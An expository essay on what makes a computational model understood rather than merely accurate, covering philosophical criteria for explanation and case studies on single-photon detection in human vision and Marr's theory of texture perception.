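# What makes a computational model understood and not merely accurate

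## What separates an understood model from an accurate one

A computational model is a procedure that turns inputs into outputs and represents some system or phenomenon, its target. A model can predict its target well even if nobody understands why it works. For example, a harbour master who has recorded the time and height of high water for many years can find the repeating pattern and print a reliable table for the coming year without knowing why the sea rises. Isaac Newton's theory of gravitation explains why. The moon pulls harder on the near side of the earth than on the far side, this difference stretches the oceans along the line to the moon, and the earth's rotation carries most coasts through two high waters a day. The theory alone predicts the tides at a particular quay less accurately than the table, because it leaves out the shape of the coast and the sea bed. But someone who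 knows the theory can work out that tides run highest when the sun and moon line up, and that a moon twice as far away would raise them with an eighth of the force. The table cannot be used to predict the effect of a more distant moon, because it is based only on tides raised by the moon at its present distance.

Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match observations not used to fit it. Researchers usually measure it by fitting the model to one part of their data, the training data, and comparing its outputs with the rest, called held-out or test data. This split guards against memorization, because a model with enough adjustable parameters can store every training example, including the noise, and still fail on new ones. It does not protect against distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was fitted on and those it is used in, such as when a new breakwater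 changes the tides that a tide table was made to predict.

Testing on held-out data also misses shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the available data but are not what the task is about. For example, a program that sorts photographs of animals may recognize cows by the grass behind them. Held-out photographs from the same farms have the same grass, so the test score stays high, and the fault becomes apparent only when the program is given a photograph of a cow on a beach.

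An explanation is an account of why a phenomenon occurs and how it would have differed if its causes had been different. A person understands the phenomenon when they can use such an account to reason about new cases, though philosophers dispute whether the account must be true. A model is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if nothing about it is secret. For example, a deep neural network consists of many layers of simple units and learns the strengths of the connections between them from data. It may have billions of these connection strengths, and its owner can inspect every one and still not know why a given input led to a given output.

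### Understanding the model and understanding its target

People who ask whether a model is understood may want to know whether anyone can follow how it works, or whether it helps anyone understand the thing it models. A rule that forecasts a storm whenever the barometer falls is about as transparent as a model can be, but it doesn't explain why storms happen. An opaque model, however, can help researchers understand what it models. If a network predicts an outcome from a set of measurements, those measurements carry information about the outcome, so researchers learn that they are worth investigating even without knowing how the network works.

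Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, asked when a deep network gives humans explanatory understanding of a real system. He framed the conditions broadly enough to fit any of the main theories of explanation, and found them hard to meet under every theory. The network would have to contain an explanation, and scientists typically do not know whether it does, so they can neither commit to the explanation nor use it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its phenomenon "link uncertainty." Beisbart accepts that scientists can use a network within a longer investigation to infer facts that matter to an explanation, and he thinks the more optimistic writers have had this use in mind.

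Examining a network's internals does not settle the matter either. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) review attempts to reverse-engineer networks that biologists use, and they describe interpretability research as being about the model and not about the world. In networks trained on protein sequences, researchers have found internal features that match binding sites and other known structures. A study of Geneformer and scGPT, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells, found that their internal circuits reflect which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which. Even a flawless account of Geneformer's circuits would therefore describe only this co-activity. Another study found that models of this kind predicted the effects of disturbing a gene no better than simpler methods did.

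### Statistical and mechanistic models

A statistical model here means a general-purpose model built only to map inputs to the right outputs. The builders of a mechanistic model also intend its parts to correspond to causes or processes in the target. To forecast an epidemic, a statistician can fit a flexible curve or a network to past case counts and project the next two weeks. An epidemiologist can instead divide the population into people who are susceptible, infected and recovered, and write equations for how fast people pass from one group to the next. If the government then closes the schools, the epidemiologist can lower the contact rate and run the equations again. The statistician's model has no contact rate to lower, so the statistician has to rely on the past data having included some closures.

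Posner and colleagues write a mechanism as a pair, m = (V, f), where V contains the entities and their properties, and f contains the activities through which they change. In the epidemic, V would be the three groups, and f would be the processes of infection and recovery. The same mechanism can describe another disease with different numbers, and they think current machine learning lacks this kind of reuse. They propose organising learning around reusable mechanisms from the start, though their design is more a blueprint than a tested system.

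A model can be partly mechanistic and partly statistical. Epidemiologists commonly estimate the contact rate in a mechanistic model from the case counts they want to predict, and engineers build known symmetries or conservation laws into neural networks. Calling a model mechanistic means that its parts are intended to correspond to parts of the target. They may not correspond to anything, and a statistical model of the same target may well predict better.

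### Five criteria

Five proposals recur about what a model needs beyond accuracy, and the nine cases in the sections that follow put them to the test.

Lord Kelvin held that understanding a subject in physics meant being able to make a mechanical model of it. That standard worked well in the mid-nineteenth century but failed with quantum theory. In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2005) started from this kind of variation and proposed a criterion of intelligibility that depends on context, so the theories that meet it can change over time. In Henk de Regt's later version, as worded in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a theory T is intelligible for scientists, in a context, if they "can recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". For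 example, someone who sees at once that tides must be bigger when the sun and moon line up has recognized such a consequence. On this account, a phenomenon is understood when it has an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the observations and does not contradict itself.

Just-so stories are a problem for de Regt's account of understanding. An explanation invented to fit the facts can be easy to use, consistent and in agreement with every observation, but according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it is hard to see why it should confer understanding. Such stories are even harder to exclude because de Regt treats consistency and agreement with observation as values that scientists may rank and apply differently from case to case.

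James Woodward's criterion, from *Making Things Happen* (2003), concerns causes. An explanation must let its user answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, where the difference comes from an intervention: a change that somebody makes to one variable from outside, and that reaches the outcome only by way of that variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation shows what this adds to prediction. P(storm | needle low) is the probability of a storm given that the barometer needle happens to be low, and it is high. P(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability of a storm after somebody has pushed the needle down, and it is no higher than on any other day. The same test deals with an old puzzle about flagpoles. Given the angle of the sun, one can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the length, yet only the height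 explains the shadow. A longer pole casts a longer shadow, whereas a second lamp that shortens the shadow leaves the pole as it was. (De Regt accepts the odd result here, and holds that in some contexts shadows do explain heights.)

An opaque simulator could in principle pass Woodward's test. Its user could enter any intervention and get the correct outcome without learning why it is correct. A defender of Woodward can answer that an explanation must show the whole pattern of dependence, while the simulator gives only one value at a time. That seems right, but it adds a requirement about what people can grasp, which was de Regt's subject.

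Writing about neuroscience in 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver required the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon. The dependencies between the variables must also correspond to causal relations between those components. A formula that reproduces the firing of a nerve cell, but whose terms stand for nothing in the cell, describes the firing without explaining it. The usual objection is that this requirement seems to exclude idealised models. Physicists treat planets as points and gases as particles that never attract one another, and most people would say that these models explain much. Kaplan and Craver can allow a partial correspondence, but then someone has to specify which parts of a model must correspond to the mechanism and which may be false, and the answer seems to vary with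 the model's purpose.

Independent grounding has no single author. It is closer to a working rule of the physical sciences: a model is better understood when people can measure its parameters apart from the data it is supposed to account for. John von Neumann reportedly joked that with four parameters he could fit an elephant, and with a fifth make it wiggle its trunk. Parameters measured elsewhere are not free to fit elephants. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes a student who models a sample of barium-137m, an unstable form of barium, with the equation

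dN/dt = −λN,

in which N is the expected number of nuclei left and λ the decay constant. The student takes λ from a separate measurement of the half-life or from published tables. The half-life is about two and a half minutes, so before counting a single decay the student can say that roughly a fifteenth of the sample will remain after ten minutes. A mismatch would then count against the equation, since there is no dial left to turn.

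Grounding a parameter in a separate measurement makes it independent of the data at hand, but not of the theory. Whoever measured the half-life, for example, assumed exponential decay in some other sample. If the theory is badly wrong, it can cause the same error in both measurements.

The fifth criterion is compression: a good model gives a short description that covers much data. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, trace it through a long tradition in computer science, including the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's dictum that comprehension is compression, and credit Daniel Wilkenfeld with bringing it into the philosophy of understanding in 2018. The exact form is a two-part code. Let L be length in bits, D the data and M the model. Then M compresses D if

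L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model. L(D|M) is the number needed to write down whatever the model leaves open. Less expected outcomes take more bits. An outcome to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an even chance takes one bit and a chance of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Adding numbers to their rain example shows the trade-off. A record of rain or no rain for every hour of a year takes 8,760 bits. Suppose rain comes only with cold fronts, at most one a day, and each front brings six hours of it. Five bits a day are enough to record the hour the front arrived, or that none did, for a total of 1,825 bits over the year. If the rule about fronts takes 500 bits to state, the total is 2,325. For a single day, the rule would be wasteful, because using it would take 505 bits and the hourly record takes only 24.

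Queloz and Beckmann use the example of a stenographer to argue against this criterion. Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed it by copying it out in shorthand. Both compressions satisfy the inequality, even though the stenographer would have learned nothing about the planets.

### Understanding as competence through predictive compression

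Queloz and Beckmann accept that understanding and compression are linked but deny that they are the same. They begin by asking why people have a concept of understanding at all. People constantly have to decide whom to rely on and learn from, and they want someone with robust competence, which means success that survives unfamiliar conditions. They can seldom observe this directly, because they see only a few past performances, mostly under routine conditions. Asking for an explanation or posing a hard case is quicker and reveals more. Queloz and Beckmann hypothesize that the concept of understanding arose as a stand-in for robust competence.

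The state that the concept picks out is possession of a mental model that captures how the parts of a domain depend on one another and so makes the domain easier to predict and to compress. The person who forms such a model is in effect trying to minimise

L(D_future | M) + λL(M),

where λ (here a weight, unrelated to the decay constant) sets how much simplicity matters against accuracy. Nobody has the future data, so people minimise the same quantity on past data, and a shortcut is exactly what lowers the first term on the past and not on the future.

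The stenographer's shorthand exploits regularities in Brahe's notation, so it will help with another catalogue in the same notation, but it doesn't shorten the description of Venus's position next month. Compression always reflects some structure, but not necessarily that of the subject. A program that makes .zip files exploits repeated strings and common letters in a text, but does not model the text's subject. A subtler case comes from logic, where Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that a single connective, "not both" (written ↑), is enough to define all the others. This reduces the vocabulary, but "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. For everyday reasoning, L(M) has shrunk but L(D|M) has grown by more, though Sheffer's result is a real advance for someone who studies logic itself.

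Their account also predicts where opacity comes from. People need models that they can remember, display to win trust, and teach, and these needs all push towards a small L(M). Training a system for accuracy alone doesn't apply this pressure. The likely result is what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, in which a model predicts well but is too complex for anyone to communicate. They put many deep networks and large climate models in this category. The formula does not by itself identify the structure that a model has captured, though. Someone still has to find out whether a network with a billion parameters resembles Kepler or the stenographer, because a low L(D|M) on the available data is compatible with either.

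### Can the system itself understand?

Freeborn uses the same two-part code to argue that deep learning systems can themselves have understanding. He is applying the word to the model instead of the people who use it. He calls this "systematic understanding" and keeps the definition deliberately minimal. A system has systematic understanding of some property of a target if it meets four conditions. It must contain an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target, and that internal model must track the property without memorizing it. Stable rules of encoding and decoding, which he calls "bridge principles", must connect the internal model to the target. The system must also be able to use the internal model to derive the property, at least approximately. One can test for memorization by changing features that should not matter, such as the lighting in a photograph, and checking whether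 the predictions hold.

Freeborn argues that a neural network can preserve the structure of its target, against the worry that it only fits curves. He accepts that a network of the common type he analyses divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a simple linear function in each, because each unit outputs zero for negative input and passes positive input through unchanged. But a surface of many flat facets can preserve the structure of a smooth target, just as a flat map can preserve which towns lie between which.

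One of Freeborn's demonstrations uses a network with 4,481 parameters, trained on 262,144 points in a cube to predict the value of a function that is zero exactly on the surface of a ring. None of the training examples were labeled with information about holes, yet the zero surface of the learned function has one hole, like the ring. It is less clear who should get credit for finding the hole, because a separate algorithm extracts the surface and a further calculation counts its holes. Freeborn includes these steps in the system in one place, but elsewhere calls the extraction a tool of the human investigator.

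Better evidence comes from a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained small networks, called probes, to infer the state of the board from the first network's internal activity, and the best probes misjudged a square about 2 per cent of the time. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network used it, the researchers altered the internal activity until the probe read a different board. The network's predicted moves shifted to those that would be legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board. A network that had only memorised move sequences would be unlikely to do this.

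In general, though, Freeborn expects such understanding to be "fractured". The network's internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the target, and its competence is often a patchwork of local rules rather than a few principles that hold everywhere. Large networks can represent almost anything, including these patchworks, and training finds them easily because it proceeds by small local improvements. They persist because little pressure to reorganise remains once the training error is low. This would explain how a system can perform impressively on a hard problem but fail on a similar, easier one.

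Whether these conditions are enough depends on what one means by "understood". Freeborn does not claim that they suffice for scientific understanding, and he leaves a causal version, which would meet Woodward's demand, for later work. A system can also satisfy all of them without people understanding it. For example, the Othello network represented the board internally, but nobody could use that representation until Li and colleagues built their probes.

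### The instrumentalist reply

An instrumentalist would say that these requirements are too demanding, because science needs only prediction. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a fairly standard empiricist version of this view: explanations have value for knowledge only as a means to "saving the phenomena", or accounting for what people observe. Anything else they offer is psychological comfort or practical convenience. The view has considerable strengths. Anyone can check a prediction, whereas a feeling of understanding is easy to come by, and many satisfying explanations have turned out false. A tide table is also more useful at the quayside than the theory alone.

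Accuracy is usually considered insufficient for understanding because a record of success covers only the cases that have come up. If one student grasps the principle and another memorizes past papers, both can get perfect marks, and we can't tell from the marks which of them will cope with a new kind of question. Queloz and Beckmann make this point about people, and it also applies to models that face a distribution shift or rely on a shortcut. It matters most for decisions, since a minister may need to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried and for which no held-out data exist.

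An instrumentalist can accept all of that and reply that it defends understanding as a means to better prediction. The reply is fair, but it leaves two questions open. The first is practical, and asks whether more testing could replace understanding. Where outcomes arrive every day, as they do for the tides, testing is easy and a long record is valuable. Where the case of interest happens only once, or where a failure kills people, nobody can build up that record first. The second question is whether knowing why has value of its own. De Regt's argument for intelligible theories assumes that it does, since he counts correct explanation among the aims of science, but a reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that he never quite says what would make it an aim.

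## Detecting a dim flash: a model derived from the physics of light

Light arrives in photons, packets of energy that an eye either absorbs whole or misses. A model of the faintest visible flash can therefore have a number of photons as a parameter, so it is a good test of independent grounding. Hecht, Shlaer and Pirenne (1942) built such a model at Columbia University to find out how many photons a person must absorb to see a flash. Their study became a classic of psychophysics, the measurement of how perception depends on physical properties of the stimulus. Later work has upheld their conclusion about the eye's receptor cells but cast doubt on their estimate of the number of photons.

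### The experiment of 1942

The experimenters wanted to use the conditions in which the eye needs the least light. Observers first sat in the dark until their eyes had adapted. The flash then appeared 20 degrees to one side of the point they were looking at, because rods, the receptor cells for night vision, are densest near there. It was blue-green, a colour rods respond to strongly. It was also tiny and lasted about a thousandth of a second, because the retina pools light only over a small area and a short time.

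The flashes averaged between 50 and 400 photons, according to the review *Testing the limits of human vision with quantum states of light* (2018), and after each one the observer said whether they had seen it. Plotting the share of "yes" answers against brightness gives a frequency-of-seeing curve, which climbs from near zero to near 100 per cent. Hecht and colleagues defined the threshold as the brightness at which an observer saw the flash 60 per cent of the time. It ranged from 54 to 148 photons at the cornea, the clear front surface of the eye. In *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors*, Pugh (2018) tabulates the average thresholds from later human studies, which run from 43 to 110 photons.

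Most of these photons never take part in seeing. The cornea reflects 4 per cent of them, the lens and fluids of the eye absorb about half of the rest, and at least 80 per cent of what reaches the retina passes straight through it. The fraction that the retina absorbs is therefore at most

0.96 × 0.50 × 0.20 ≈ 0.10.

That leaves about 5 photons out of 54 and about 14 out of 148. Both are upper limits, since the retina might let through more than 80 per cent.

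### From photon counts to a curve

A lamp does not deliver the same number of photons every time, even at a fixed setting. The photons arrive independently of one another, so a flash that averages 100 may contain 90 or 112, and the counts follow the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a steady average rate. Losses inside the eye do not change this. Each photon gets through or fails to by chance, so the number absorbed is also Poisson, with a smaller average. If that average is a, the chance of absorbing exactly k photons is e^(−a) a^k / k!. Suppose that an observer sees a flash whenever they absorb at least n photons. The chance of seeing it is then one minus the chance of absorbing fewer:

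P = 1 − Σ e^(−a) a^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to n − 1.

The number n sets how steeply P rises. With n = 1, the observer misses a flash only when they absorb no photons, which has probability e^(−a), so they see half the flashes when a is 0.69. If the light is halved from there, they see 29 per cent of flashes, and if it is doubled, they see 75 per cent. With n = 6, they see half the flashes when a is 5.67, 7 per cent when that light is halved, and 97 per cent when it is doubled. The curve is steeper because chance fluctuations are proportionally smaller when the count is larger.

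The experimenters could read n from the slope without knowing how much light the eye loses. If the eye absorbs a fraction q of the N photons at the cornea, then a = qN. On a graph with a logarithmic scale of brightness, changing q shifts the whole curve sideways without changing its shape. *Multiplication noise in the human visual system at threshold* (Teich, Prucnal and colleagues, 1982) reports that Hecht and colleagues got between five and eight photons this way, though most later writers quote five to seven. The earlier estimate of 5 to 14 came from counting losses, which uses the curve's position and what is known of the eye's optics.

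The image of the flash covered about 500 rods in the usual account of the experiment, and 240 by Pugh's estimate. If six photons fall at random on 500 rods, two will land in the same rod only about 3 per cent of the time. With 240 rods, the figure is about 6 per cent. Observers saw the flashes far more often than that, so a rod must be able to respond to a single photon, though nobody had yet recorded a rod's electrical response to one.

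### A measured parameter and a fitted one

Someone who had never heard of photons could have fitted the same answers with a general S-shaped curve, such as

P = 1 / (1 + (N₅₀/N)^s),

where N₅₀ is the brightness seen half the time and s is a free slope. With s = 4.3, halving and doubling the light give 5 and 95 per cent, against 7 and 97 for the Poisson model with n = 6. It would take several hundred flashes at one brightness to tell 5 per cent from 7. Nor is the S-curve more flexible, since each model has two numbers to adjust: N₅₀ and s in one, q and n in the other.

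A slope of 4.3 summarises one set of answers. If another laboratory found 3.5, nobody could say which was mistaken or what in the eye might account for the difference. The values of n and q, however, have to fit other facts. If the slope had implied that observers needed 40 photons, the model would have been in doubt, because an eye that absorbs at most a tenth of 148 photons cannot absorb 40.

The Poisson model also predicts the effects of changes nobody has tried. If an observer's lens clouds over and lets through half as much light, the threshold at the cornea should double and the slope should stay the same. If a new lamp delivers exactly one photon, an observer with n = 6 should never see the flash. The S-curve has no term for the lens or the lamp, so its user would have to collect new answers and refit the curve.

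### Barlow's noise in the dark

Real observers sometimes see a flash when there is no light, but the Poisson model predicts that they never do, because P is zero when a is zero. In a similar experiment at about the same time, the Dutch physicist van der Velden also got a conflicting result, n = 2.

Horace Barlow proposed an explanation for both in 1956. He supposed that the eye produces events in darkness that the brain cannot distinguish from absorbed photons, and called them "dark light". If an average of d such events occur while the observer is watching for a flash, the average count is a + d instead of a, and n becomes the total that the observer requires before answering yes. Bialek (2002) recounts in *Thinking about the brain* that Hecht and colleagues mixed in blank trials to make sure that observers never reported a flash when there was none, which forced them to set a high threshold.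 Van der Velden's lower figure would make sense if his observers had set theirs lower. Bialek adds that the explanation works only if people can adjust their thresholds.

An example with invented numbers shows how noise affects the fit. Suppose d is 10 and an observer says yes at 18 events or more. The observer will raise a false alarm on 1.4 per cent of the blanks and see half of the flashes that add an average of 7.7 absorbed photons. If the light is halved, the observer will see 16 per cent of the flashes, and if it is doubled, 95 per cent. An experimenter who ignored the noise would infer from the slope of this rise that the observer needed three or four photons. If the observer instead says yes at 12 events or more, flashes that add an average of only 1.7 absorbed photons are seen half the time, but false alarms rise to 30 per cent.

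Teich and colleagues found a trade-off of this kind in four men who watched for laser flashes in blocks of 60 trials, ten of them blank. In some sessions the men answered cautiously, and in others the experimenters asked them to be "more daring" and say yes whenever a flash might have been there. On average, the men needed 147 photons at the cornea to see 60 per cent of flashes when their false-alarm rate was 1 per cent, but only 34 when it was 33 per cent. Teich and colleagues calculated from their own model that the men could detect a single photon at the retina 60 per cent of the time if they also said yes to 55 per cent of the blanks.

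Once noise is in the model, the slope no longer determines n. In a lecture, *Photon detection near the absolute threshold of vision* (2006), the neuroscientist Greg Field showed three fits to the data of Teich and colleagues:

| Fit | Photons counted, per 100 at the cornea | Noise events per rod per second | Threshold n |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 4.4 | none | 5 |
| Low noise | 4.9 | about 0.01 | 10 when cautious, 8 when daring |
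| High noise | 11.5 | about 0.06 | 45 when cautious, 40 when daring |

The first fit cannot produce false alarms, so the data rule it out. The other two can, and their thresholds differ more than fourfold. Many researchers had taken observers' sensitivity as evidence that the retina passes on the rods' signals without adding noise of its own. In *Retinal processing near absolute threshold*, Field, Sampath and Rieke (2005) argued that this interpretation "is not unique".

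The conclusion about single rods holds either way. In the high-noise fit, noise accounts for about 32 of the 45 events on average, and photons for about 13. If those photons are scattered over 240 or more rods, about 95 per cent of them would still land in a rod that no other photon hits.

### Recordings from single rods

Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau measured the response directly in the late 1970s by drawing single toad rods into a fine glass electrode. A steady current flows through a rod in darkness. In their recordings and later ones from monkeys and mice, one absorbed photon reduced this current by 2 to 5 per cent at the peak of the response. With very dim flashes, responses and failures occurred in the proportions that the Poisson distribution predicts. This confirmed what Hecht and colleagues had inferred from observers' yes-or-no answers about 35 years earlier.

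The recordings also revealed Barlow's noise. Rods in complete darkness occasionally produced a response of the same size and shape as their response to a photon. Pugh gives the rate as 0.006 per second in primates, or about one event per rod every three minutes. Even this low rate adds up, because thousands of rods feed into a single output cell of the retina. The likely cause is heat, which can trigger a molecule of rhodopsin, the rods' light-absorbing pigment, as a photon would. If so, warmth should make vision in the dark worse, and experiments on frogs cited in *Retinal and post-retinal contributions to the quantum efficiency of the human eye* (2012) found that sensitivity fell as temperature rose.

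The amount of noise was now something that people could measure in two ways. A mouse study that Pugh co-authored put a faint steady light behind the flash and recorded how bright the flash then had to be. Background light that is much weaker than the eye's own dark light should make almost no difference, while stronger light should raise the threshold. The curve fitted to the mice's behaviour was

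ΔI = ΔI₀ (1 + I/I_dark)^0.9,

where I is the background, ΔI the threshold and ΔI₀ its value in darkness. A background equal to the dark light thus raises the threshold by a factor of 2^0.9, or nearly two. The value of I_dark that fitted the behaviour matched the 0.012 events per second that another group had recorded from mouse rods.

The match between behaviour and recordings is rougher for humans. In a lecture, Field put the noise inferred from behaviour at 0.01 to 0.03 events per rod per second, against 0.005 to 0.01 in recordings. This favours the low-noise fit, but that fit implies that fewer than 5 of every 100 photons at the cornea count towards seeing, which Field considered very low. One possible reason for such low efficiency is that the connection between rods and the next cells in the retina, the rod bipolar cells, blocks small signals, which removes most of the rods' noise but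 also many of their responses to photons. If the efficiency is really higher, something other than these heat-triggered events must add the missing noise.

### One photon at a time

In all these experiments, the number of photons varied from flash to flash. Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, instead used a crystal that occasionally splits an ultraviolet photon into a pair. When a camera detected one of the pair, the other was probably on its way to the observer's eye. Each trial had two intervals, 0.8 seconds apart, and the observer had to choose the one with the photon and rate their confidence. Observers could not answer "neither", so a reluctance to report faint flashes could not mask a weak signal. An observer who needs six photons to see a flash, and whose eye has no noise, would be guessing and so would be right half the time.

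Three young men completed 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 qualified as single-photon trials. They chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of these. A margin this small is expected, because the photon reached the eye in only about 20 per cent of the qualifying trials, and Tinsley and colleagues assumed that the eye registers about 30 per cent of the photons that reach it. A photon therefore produced a signal in the retina in about 6 per cent of the trials. Even a perfect observer would have to guess in the other 94 per cent, and so would choose correctly in only about 53 per cent of all qualifying trials.

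Guessing alone would produce a score of at least 51.6 per cent about 5.5 per cent of the time (P = 0.0545), which just misses the usual standard of 5 per cent. Adding results from a dimmed laser that averaged one photon per flash lowered this probability to 1.4 per cent. In the control trials, where the camera detected no photon, the men scored 50.5 per cent. That is 1.1 percentage points below their score in the single-photon trials, a difference about the size of its standard error and therefore weak evidence. The 242 single-photon trials in which they reported high confidence are better evidence, because they were right in 60 per cent of those, compared with 50.7 per cent of the high-confidence controls. No observer's score was significant alone, so the result depends on pooling the scores of all three.

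The men also did better, at 56 per cent, when the camera had registered another photon within the previous ten seconds. Tinsley and colleagues suggest that one photon briefly makes the visual system more sensitive to the next. If that is right, even Barlow's version of the model is incomplete, because it treats each flash as independent of earlier ones.

Reviewers have described this evidence with varying confidence. Pugh accepts that a well-trained observer can occasionally detect one photon, and notes that the same men had an ordinary conventional threshold of 73 photons at the cornea. *Introduction to Quantum Ophthalmology* (2026) describes the detection rate as "significantly above chance" and does not mention how close the main result was. Takeshita, Smeds and Ala-Laurila (2017), in *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways*, stress how few of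 the rods' responses get through, and cite single-photon work which concluded that people in the dark detect hardly any of them.

### What the physics settled

The 1942 model gained acceptance because it correctly predicted that a single rod can respond to a single photon. The prediction followed from how few photons arrived and how many rods the flash covered. It did not depend on the exact value of n, the number of absorbed photons needed to see the flash. Physiologists later confirmed the prediction with instruments, without relying on the observers' answers.

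The figure of five to seven had weaker support than the agreement between slope and losses suggested. Both methods assumed that the eye has no noise, and the one based on losses was too imprecise to reveal the mistake. In the invented example above, the slope would give an estimate of three or four photons when the eye had absorbed 7.7. A twofold error like that could easily go unnoticed when the estimate from losses ranged from 5 to 14. The losses are also uncertain. If the eye registers 30 per cent of the photons at the cornea, as Tinsley and colleagues assumed, instead of at most 10, the thresholds of 1942 correspond to between 16 and 44 photons. Teich and colleagues pointed out in 1982 that nobody had directly measured the number absorbed.

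The simple account is still in use. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes* (2025), a paper on depth perception, repeats the figure of five to seven photons and attributes the limits of seeing faint light to the randomness of the light itself. But because n stood for photons, Barlow could ask what else in the eye might be mistaken for a photon, and others could look for it in the rods. If the model had used a free slope instead, the noise would have slightly changed the value of s, and nobody would have had a reason to look for it.

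According to Takeshita and colleagues, estimates of the fewest absorbed photons a person can detect still range from a few to several tens. They attribute part of the uncertainty to a stage deep in the retina that removes nearly all single-photon responses from one of its two main pathways. They propose repeating the 1942 experiment against a faint background, just bright enough to let those responses through. If that stage limits human vision, the added light should change how well people see the flash.

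## Telling textures apart: Marr's case for clean theories

Physics supplied the main quantity in the flash experiments, the number of photons, but it supplies no such quantity for much of vision. People can see at a glance where a lawn ends and a gravel path begins, even when both reflect the same amount of light, and the laws of optics don't predict which differences between two surfaces will stand out. In the 1960s and 1970s, Bela Julesz of Bell Laboratories worked towards a short rule for this, which later experiments refuted. The vision scientist David Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the rule as a test case to argue what a good theory of vision, or of any other information processing, should look like.

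### The theory of a computation and the algorithm

Marr divided the solution of an information-processing problem into two parts. The first, which he called the theory of the computation, explains what a system computes and why. The second, the algorithm, is a procedure for carrying out the computation, and one theory can have many algorithms.

His example was the Fourier transform, which takes a signal, such as a recorded sound, and gives the strength of each pure wave needed to rebuild it. For a signal of N samples x₀, x₁ and so on, the wave numbered k has the coefficient

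X_k = Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N), summed from n = 0 to N − 1.

Computing the discrete Fourier transform of N samples term by term takes about N² multiplications, or roughly a million for 1,024 samples. The Fast Fourier Transform reuses intermediate results and needs about N log₂ N, or roughly 10,000. An optical bench can do the same job in parallel with laser light and lenses. The formula describes what all three methods compute, so someone who knows it can see that they are doing the same thing. Marr noted that when Shmuel Winograd found a still faster algorithm in 1976, nobody learned anything new about Fourier analysis.

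Marr thought that a theory of this kind was permanent. Like a mathematical theorem, it only has to be established once. But it must have enough content. "Take the opponent's king" states the goal of chess, but Marr did not accept it as an adequate account of the problem a chess player solves. He gave no rule for telling an adequate theory from an empty one and was content to leave that to judgement.

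### Type 1 and Type 2

A problem that divides in this way has what Marr called a Type 1, or clean, theory. Other problems may have only a Type 2 theory, because many processes act on one another at once and their "interaction is its own simplest description". Marr regarded the two types as the ends of a spectrum. In terms of the two-part code described earlier, no model of a Type 2 problem is much shorter than a full account of what happens. Marr suggested protein folding as an example, since a long chain of amino acids bends and twists under many influences. Only a few influences matter at any moment, but those few are decisive, and most of the influences matter at some point. A simplified theory must leave some out, so it will probably fail.

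Most AI programs of the time were Type 2, and Marr thought this was dangerous. Writing a large program involves hundreds of minor decisions, which can hide the few that matter. Suppose a program separates lawns from gravel with 200 hand-written rules, but works only because one of them compares the directions of short lines. That rule could be the beginning of a clean theory, but the programmer may never pick it out from the others. Marr therefore advised researchers to start with problems that probably had clean theories. He also thought a Type 2 program was interesting only if it worked, since that might be its only virtue. He wanted researchers to judge large programs that performed poorly "very harshly".

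Marr also warned against insisting on a clean theory where there is none. Failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. But evolution added abilities to the visual system one at a time, as they helped animals survive, so he saw no reason why a single theory should cover them all. He suspected that English grammar might also lack a clean theory and be a collection of conventions for turning thoughts into strings of words.

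Marr's book *Vision*, published in 1982 after his death, replaced the two parts with three levels. The top level is the theory of the computation, the middle level is the algorithm and the representations it uses, and the third is the physical hardware, which in 1977 had mainly been a reason for choosing one algorithm over another. Researchers cite the three levels far more often than the two types, although the levels alone offer no guidance on a problem that lacks a theory of the computation.

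### Julesz's conjecture

Julesz showed people pairs of side-by-side areas of black and white dots and asked which pairs they could tell apart at a glance. He and his colleagues conjectured that people could do this only if the two areas differed in their first- or second-order statistics.

Yellott (1993), in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*, explains these statistics with a game of chance. Throw a point at random onto the image. The probability that it lands on black is the first-order statistic, which is simply the share of the image that is black. Now throw a needle of a fixed length, always pointing in the same direction. The probability that both ends land on black is a second-order statistic, and there is one for every length and direction. Third-order statistics use the corners of triangles, and so on. On a grid of C columns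 and R rows, where p(c, r) is 1 for a black cell and 0 for a white one, the second-order statistic for a step of n columns and m rows is

s₂(n, m) = (1/CR) Σ p(c, r) p(c + n, r + m),

summed over all the cells. In noise made by tossing a fair coin for each cell, half the cells are black, and both ends of any needle land on black a quarter of the time, apart from small effects at the edges. Vertical stripes one cell wide are also half black. But two cells side by side are never both black, and two cells that are two columns apart are both black half the time. The stripes therefore differ from the noise in their second-order statistics, and anyone can see the difference.

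The conjecture was short and applied to any two textures. The reason for it was that an image contains far more triples of points than pairs, so a fast visual process with limited capacity might use only pairs. Many experiments in the 1970s failed to refute the conjecture.

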